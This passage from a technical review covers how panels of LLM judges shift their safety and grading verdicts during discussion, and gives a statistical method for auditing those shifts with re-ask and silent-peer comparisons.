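Yang estimated this pull by starting groups at different opinions and seeing where they ended. On debatable claims, such as whether remote work is good, κ was close to zero for all four models tested, and the groups averaged their opinions. On settled facts, the results depended on the model. When asked what percentage of the Earth's surface is water, groups of Qwen copies ended near 71 whether they had started at 15 or 90, while DeepSeek and Gemini groups ended near where they started. A model's usual answer to a factual question therefore predicted the direction of the shift for some models and had almost no effect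 on others. Grading an essay is probably more like judging a debatable claim, and checking a factual answer is probably more like judging a settled one, but Yang didn't test grading.

### Simulated and human foreign-policy groups

If AI panels responded to discussion as people do, forecasters could use decades of research on juries and committees. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) may seem to be evidence that they do. It recreated foreign-policy experiments in which people had deliberated in 406 groups of equals and 365 groups with a leader. A GPT-4o agent with a persona based on survey data played each participant.

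Each of the three experiments compared two versions of a scenario. The first experiment described the results of a policy as lives lost or lives saved, to see whether losses made people take more risk. The second varied whether a military incident had caused deaths, to see whether people would judge it more hostile. The third attributed the same proposal to different sources. Each experiment used two kinds of group, which gave six comparisons of human and simulated effects. The effects had the same sign in five comparisons. In four, they also agreed on whether the effect was positive, negative or not statistically significant.

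These are treatment effects, meaning differences between groups that saw different versions, not deliberation shifts. AI agents can show the same treatment effect as people but shift in the opposite direction after discussion. Suppose 60% of people choose the risky policy before discussion when they read about lives lost, and 40% when they read about lives saved. Discussion raises both figures by 10 points. If AI agents start from the same figures and discussion lowers both by 10 points, the treatment effect is 20 points for both people and AI agents, but the shifts are opposite.

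Discussion may not explain why the simulated groups agreed with the human groups. In the original human experiments, deliberation did not significantly weaken the effects found among individuals, and the simulated individuals had already matched the human results on all three tasks. The simulated groups could have matched simply by reacting to the scenarios as the simulated individuals did. Also, if each of the six signs had a 50% chance of matching, five or more would match 11% of the time.

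On two of the three tasks, the simulated members' final answers were also more tightly clustered than the human ones. The agents played particular people, whereas an LLM judge usually applies a rubric. Zhu and colleagues recommend using simulations to choose which human experiments to run. The study supports that use, but it gives no reason to expect AI graders to shift as juries do.

### Ranking the predictors

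The ranking below is for AI panels. It puts more weight on tests with live discussion and on results that hold across several models.

| Rank | Predictor | Forecast | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Majority in the first vote | The majority grows | Unreliable for one-vote majorities |
| 2 | Ease of moving the judges each way | They move toward the easier verdict, unless the other side starts far enough ahead | Varies greatly with the model and prompt, and direction is largely untested in live panels |
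| 3 | Strict and lenient roles | The score falls toward the strict judge's | One set of experiments, and two of six models were exceptions |
| 4 | The model's usual answer | Ratings move toward it | Little effect on debatable questions |
| 5 | Initial lean on a rating scale | Ratings become more extreme | AI groups mostly met in the middle |
| 6 | The direction in which human groups shift | The panel copies them | No direct test supports it for AI graders |

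The first two predictors, the majority and ease, belong together because the tipping point depends on both. The majority ranks higher because it has predicted outcomes in several live experiments, while the evidence for ease comes mostly from scripted peers. The low rank of initial lean applies only to ratings. It has much better support in human groups, where most members start on the same side and bring different arguments.

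### When no forecast is justified

A forecaster who doesn't know the exact tipping point can still predict the direction if the harsh share of the first vote is above every plausible tipping point or below every one. The four models with enough data had tipping points from 2% to 62%. If six graders were copies of one of these models, but the forecaster didn't know which, four votes for "unsafe" (67%) would be enough to predict that the harsh share will grow under the squared rule. Three votes (50%) would not be enough, because the panel would be above the tipping point for three of the models and below it for the fourth. One vote (17%) would also leave the direction unclear.

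In a small panel, the result is uncertain even when the tipping point is known. Under the squared rule with equal ease, if a panel starts split two to one and deliberates until it is unanimous, the majority still loses one time in four. A forecast for a single case should therefore be a probability, and when the first vote is at the tipping point, the forecast is no better than a coin toss.

For a unanimous panel, the formula predicts no change because no opposing faction can influence the judges. Yet Keshmirian and colleagues' groups became more accepting of personal harm although the models had initially leaned toward condemning it, and Hu and Qu's models became harsher when six silent peers were present. A forecast of "no change" is justified only if the judges also keep their verdicts when asked again.

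A forecast based on votes is not justified if one judge holds decisive information, as in Mansuri and colleagues' hiring panels, or can run a check during the discussion. It is also not justified if the setup has changed since the judges were last measured. A new model version, a reworded rubric or a requirement to reach consensus can each affect how easily a judge changes its vote.

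## How can a panel be audited for directional shifts?

An auditor can detect a directional shift by running the same items through a panel with and without discussion. The auditor counts the verdicts that change in each direction, then subtracts the changes that also occur when judges answer again alone. The auditor needs to report both the net shift and how easily each verdict changes, because the two can differ in direction. Published experiments support the individual steps, but none of the experiments described here combines them all.

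### Preparing the judges and the items

The auditor starts by recording the judgement each judge makes privately before deliberation, including any score or confidence rating. The auditor also saves the exact model version, the prompt and the order of the answer options, because changing any of these can change verdicts even without deliberation.

The items need known answers, and they should fill all four cells of this table, because each cell can reveal a different effect of discussion:

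| Item | First judged safe | First judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | New false alarms | Corrected false alarms |
| Harmful | Corrected misses | New misses |

Carro and colleagues could balance their experiment because they assigned the judges' beliefs. An auditor who wants to study the judges' own opinions has to balance the items instead, which takes more work. For example, if a panel wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts, the auditor has to screen about 2,000 harmless posts to find 100 that the panel wrongly flags.

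An unbalanced set of test items can determine which way a panel appears to shift. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), panels of models looked for faulty steps in chains of reasoning, and discussion removed flags more often than it recovered missed faults. The paper suggests that this may be partly because false flags were more common than misses on the test items. A set with more misses might have produced the opposite shift.

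Human labels are not fully reliable either. When Feng and colleagues showed people the same pairs of answers in both orders, people gave inconsistent preferences on up to 33% of pairs. Labels are more reliable on items where several people agree, but those items also tend to be easier, so an audit based on them would probably underestimate how much a panel shifts.

Using another LLM judge to supply the answers is cheaper but riskier. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated studies that treated an LLM judge's scores as human scores. For ratings on a scale, false findings were most common when the judge's agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, a level that researchers often call almost perfect. For yes-or-no labels, higher agreement made false findings less common but did not eliminate them. Arawjo recommends collecting at least 15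 human labels on a random subset, using them to estimate the judge's bias, and correcting the results for it.

### Running each item in several ways

From the same first judgements, the auditor continues each item in separate arms:

| Arm | What a judge sees before its final verdict | What the arm measures |
|---|---|---|
| Plain re-ask | The item and its own first answer | Changes that need no peers |
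| Silent peers | The same, plus peers who state no verdict | The effect of a social setting and a longer prompt |
| Discussion | The peers' real verdicts and reasons | The full change |
| Swapped discussion | The same, with speaking order or roles exchanged | Whether the direction depends on who speaks first or plays which role |

The silent-peer arm matters because extra text can change answers even when it contains no opinion. In Hu and Qu's experiment on factual and reasoning questions, six lines of neutral reminders overturned 19.7% of correct answers, nearly twice as many as simply asking again. The silent messages should therefore be about as long as the real ones. In their safety experiment, Hu and Qu matched the number of peers but not the length or wording of the peers' messages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stated verdict.

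Swapping the speaking order can change who has influence and how accurate the group is. *When Order Matters* (2026) put one strong model in a debate with two weaker ones. When the strong model spoke first, it had more influence and the group was more accurate than when it spoke last. If judges compare two texts, the auditor should also reverse the order of the texts. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), even MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order was reversed. An auditor who swaps strict and lenient roles must also collect new first judgements, because a role changes what a judge decides alone.

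Repeating every run shows how much the results vary, but adding new items is usually a better use of the budget than adding many repeats. In Sunkavalli's study of essay marking, nine of twelve judges gave acceptably reproducible scores with one run, and the other three needed two. Discussions probably vary more than solo marks, since one changed vote can affect every later message. With five judges, 400 items, three repeats and one round of revision, the first judgements and the four arms take 30,000 model calls.

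For each arm, the auditor reports false alarms and misses for both the average judge and the panel. Hu and Qu also recommend calculating the panel error rate that the judges' individual error rates would produce if their errors were independent. With silent peers, this calculation came within one percentage point of their panel's actual false-alarm rate. A close match means the problem lies in the judges' own verdicts, so a small change to the voting rule is unlikely to fix it.

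### Forty changed verdicts

Suppose a panel judges 400 items before and after discussion, using the same majority rule both times. Before discussion, it labels 300 safe and 100 unsafe.

| First verdict | Safe after discussion | Unsafe after discussion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 272 | 28 | 300 |
| Unsafe | 12 | 88 | 100 |
| Total | 284 | 116 | 400 |

The share of "unsafe" verdicts rises from 25% to 29%, so the net shift is 4 percentage points toward harshness.

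McNemar's test checks whether a net shift this large could be chance. It ignores the 360 items whose verdicts stayed the same. If discussion had no tendency to make the panel harsher or more lenient overall, each of the 40 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 28 to 12 is

p = 2 × [C(40, 0) + C(40, 1) + … + C(40, 12)] / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.017

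where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of 40. Arawjo prefers a variant for small samples called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the exact split observed. It gives about 0.012 here.

Judging the same items twice also saves money because the audit needs fewer items. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of models and found that a paired test typically needed less than half as many items as a formula for two unrelated samples would require.

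The panel became harsher overall, and chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But it changed 28 of 300 "safe" verdicts (9.3%) and 12 of 100 "unsafe" verdicts (12%), so the rate of change was slightly higher toward leniency. The net shift was toward harshness only because the panel started with three times as many "safe" verdicts.

The difference between 9.3% and 12% could easily be chance (p is about 0.4), so these figures don't establish that either direction is easier. They do show why a net shift can't be carried over to a different mix of items. If x is the share of items first judged unsafe, and the two rates of change stay the same, then

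net shift = 9.3% × (1 − x) − 12% × x

| First judged unsafe | Net shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 5% | +8.3 |
| 25% | +4.0 |
| 50% | −1.3 |

The same panel would look harsher on a stream of mostly harmless posts than on an evenly balanced test set. An auditor who balances the items should therefore report the two rates separately and weight them by the mix of cases the panel will judge in use.

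The table of changes also can't show whether discussion helped, because the same net shift of 4 points can come from mostly correct or mostly mistaken changes. If 22 of the 28 newly flagged items are harmful and 8 of the 12 newly passed items are harmless, discussion corrected 30 verdicts and made 10 correct ones wrong. If those counts are instead 6 and 4, it corrected 10 and made 30 wrong.

### Subtracting the re-ask arm

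Now suppose that the same panel answers again without discussion, and its verdicts change as follows:

| | After discussion | After re-asking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe to unsafe | 28 (9.3%) | 20 (6.7%) | 8 (2.7 points) |
| Unsafe to safe | 12 (12%) | 8 (8%) | 4 (4 points) |
| Net shift | +4 points | +3 points | +1 point |

Three points of the four-point shift toward harshness appear when judges are asked again without any discussion. McNemar's test on the original 40 changes couldn't show this because it compares only first and final verdicts, so it can't distinguish a consistent effect of re-asking from an effect of peers.

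To test whether discussion itself had a directional effect, the auditor compares the final verdicts from the two arms item by item. If 14 items are judged unsafe only after discussion and 10 only after re-asking, the same exact test on these 24 items gives p ≈ 0.54, so there is no good evidence of such an effect.

A result like this doesn't prove that the effect is zero. If the two arms disagree on 6% of items, an audit needs about 290 items for an 80% chance of detecting a net difference of 4 points, and about 4,700 for a 1-point difference. An auditor should decide before starting what size of shift would be too small to matter.

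### Ceilings and regression toward the mean

A judge whose rating is already near the top of the scale can't raise it much. In Hu and Qu's safety experiment, silent peers alone raised Gemma's average severity rating for harmless items from 0.6 to 7.6 out of 10, and peers who said "unsafe" raised it little further. Mistral stayed near 0 with silent peers and rose to about 6 when they said "unsafe". Someone who compared only the effect of saying "unsafe" would conclude that Gemma resists its peers, but its ratings were already high. On a set of offensive dialogues, where Gemma's ratings started lower, the same message raised them by 2.2 points. Auditors should include items with low, middling and high first ratings, and report how far each judge's ratings could still move.

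Regression toward the mean distorts the rates at which verdicts change. Suppose a judge has a 30% chance of labeling each of 100 borderline posts "unsafe", independently on each run. It labels about 30 posts "unsafe" on the first run. On the second, about 21 of those 30 become "safe", and about 21 of the other 70 become "unsafe". The total stays the same, but 70% of the "unsafe" verdicts have changed and only 30% of the "safe" ones, so the judge seems to move much more easily toward leniency. Noise alone always makes the rarer verdict look less stable, and this could account for some of the 12% in the worked example.

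The re-ask arm contains the same noise, so subtracting it removes much of the distortion. Auditors who sort items by initial lean should also use one solo run for sorting and a separate one as the first judgement. Sunkavalli used a similar check on essay marks. AI judges seemed to overrate the weakest fifth of Brazilian essays by 62 points out of 1,000 and underrate the strongest fifth by 216, but unreliable human marks alone would produce some of this pattern. Sunkavalli therefore took English essays that two people had marked, sorted them by one person's marks and compared the AI judges' marks with the other's. The pattern remained in two of the four sets of essays, disappeared in one and reversed in the other.

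### Repeated runs and repeated tests

Counting repeated runs as separate items makes weak evidence look very strong. If the auditor runs the worked example five times and gets the same changes each time, the totals are 140 changes in one direction and 60 in the other. Treating these as 200 independent changes would lower p from 0.017 to less than one in ten million, even though the audit still covers only 400 items. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) compares this mistake, called pseudoreplication, to treating one person who reads 40 sentences as 40 people.

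The simplest remedy is to combine the repeats into one verdict per item before testing. Another is to resample whole items, each with all its runs and judges, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does. Hao and colleagues did this with their five copies of GPT-4o. Arawjo warns that with fewer than 100 items, resampling usually gives intervals that are too narrow.

Near-duplicate items cause the same problem. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents act only with authorization, notes that McNemar's test requires independence between items but not between the two verdicts on one item. Ten rewordings of one threatening post provide closer to one item's worth of evidence than ten. Judges on the same panel aren't independent either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that they share mistakes even before they talk.

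An audit that runs many tests will find some shifts by chance. Six judges, four arms and two kinds of error give 48 tests, of which two or three should fall below p = 0.05 even if there are no real shifts. The auditor can avoid this by choosing one main comparison in advance, such as the panel's false alarms after discussion versus after re-asking, and treating the other results as leads to check on new items.

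### When the model changes

An audit applies only to the model versions tested. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same developers, and average severity changed in all five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 1,000-point scale, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite marked 125 points higher than Nova Lite. A provider also withdrew one of the judges partway through the study.

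A small set of fixed items can reveal many such changes. Marking the same 20 essays with both versions would have detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, would have required about 100 essays.

This check covers only how a judge marks alone. A new version could keep the same average severity and still give way to its peers more often, so the fixed set should include some items for the discussion and re-ask arms. If either result changes, the auditor has to repeat the full audit.

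### Voting first and keeping the first vote

Having judges vote before discussion requires one call per judge and provides the baseline for every later check. It may also make some judges less likely to change their verdicts. GPT-4.1, for example, rarely abandoned a verdict it had already given but usually adopted one it read before answering. The panel can still shift after an initial vote.

Keeping the first vote as the official verdict stops the shift. Discussion can still produce comments for a human reader, but it can't change the result. *Debate or Vote* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why this may sacrifice little accuracy. In its basic model, debate doesn't change accuracy on average, so most of the gain from using several agents comes from the vote. That may not hold in a more general version of the model.

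Hao and colleagues' results show the practical trade-off on 4,900 multiple-choice questions:

| Method | Accuracy of the majority | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| First vote only | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Re-asking each copy alone | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Sharing answers and reasoning | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Compared with full discussion, keeping the first vote lowered accuracy by 1.1 percentage points and halved the number of tokens (the units of text that developers charge for). Re-asking recovered those points with far fewer tokens than discussion used, though it can cause a directional shift of its own. The panels in this test were copies of one model answering factual questions. The first vote would be a worse choice for a panel like Mansuri and colleagues' hiring panels, in which each member held information that the others lacked.

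### Robust averages and judge generosity

Acharya and colleagues corrupted some of the judges' scores to test the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores. When they set 30% of a three-judge panel's scores to random combinations of the lowest and highest values, the geometric median had about 19% less error than the mean. On uncorrupted scores, it usually had about 1% more error than the mean, and at most 6.4% more.

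Taking the geometric median of the judges' scores requires no extra model calls and protects a panel from one outlying judge, but it doesn't correct a shift that all the judges share. If discussion makes every judge one point harsher, the median also becomes one point harsher. In a panel of three, two bad judges can also defeat it. Acharya and colleagues' analysis doesn't cover judges who influence one another, so the median is safest to use on first judgements, before an outlying score can affect the other judges. For a yes-or-no verdict, a majority vote already works like a median.

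Measuring judges' generosity before they deliberate shows which ones tend to score high or low. *AGENTS-AS-PEERS* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge's generosity as the average score it gives to all the other models' answers. In the study, 12 models answered 420 questions and scored one another, which took 55,440 judgements and almost four hours for the main ranking. Models that received higher scores tended to be less generous, partly because a strong model's own answers are left out of the set it scores, which makes that set slightly weaker. An auditor can avoid this bias by having every judge score the same texts from outside the panel.

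Subtracting each judge's average bias from its scores helps, but many errors remain. Sunkavalli estimated the bias from human-marked essays, and the judges' typical error fell from 191 points to 167 when the estimate used 10 essays and to 160 when it used 100. The correction can also replace one kind of error with another. With a pass mark of 600 points, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays. After correction with 100 marked essays, it wrongly failed 10%, but the share it wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%. The human marking has to be repeated for every new model version, and correcting solo scores doesn't show how a judge will respond to its peers.

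### Neutral roles, warnings and human review

In Song and colleagues' experiment, giving both judges neutral roles removed most of the extra error that strict and lenient roles had caused. The average error on essays was 0.935 with opposed roles, 0.733 with neutral roles and 0.644 with a single judge. The single judge was more accurate than the neutral pair and also cheaper, because the pair needed ten calls per essay. Neutral roles have another drawback if the strict judge was there to find faults that others overlook.

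Warning judges about peer pressure is easy but unreliable. Of the three instructions Hu and Qu tried, telling judges to think independently worked best, but it restored fewer than half of Qwen2.5-7B's shifted verdicts. A reminder of accountability restored 28% and a general call for vigilance 19%. The ranking varied between datasets and directions.

People can also review only the items on which discussion changed the panel's verdict. No experiment described here tests this directly, and the nearest evidence concerns other signals of doubt. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) proposes sending questions to people when AI agents disagree or lack confidence, but cautions that showing reviewers the models' reasoning may not improve their decisions. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a judge passes the items it is unsure about to a stronger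 model, which doesn't see the first verdict. The stronger model costs money only on those items, but it can't correct errors that both judges make.

These results suggest that reviewers should reach their own verdicts before they read the panel's discussion. In the worked example, they would check the 40 of 400 items (10%) whose verdicts changed, though the panel also changed 28 verdicts when it merely answered again. Reviewers would also miss every error that discussion left in place. If discussion made 10 correct verdicts wrong and another 60 were wrong both before and after, they would see only 10 of the 70 errors. Adding a random sample of unchanged verdicts would let them estimate how many errors they are missing, but it would take more human work.
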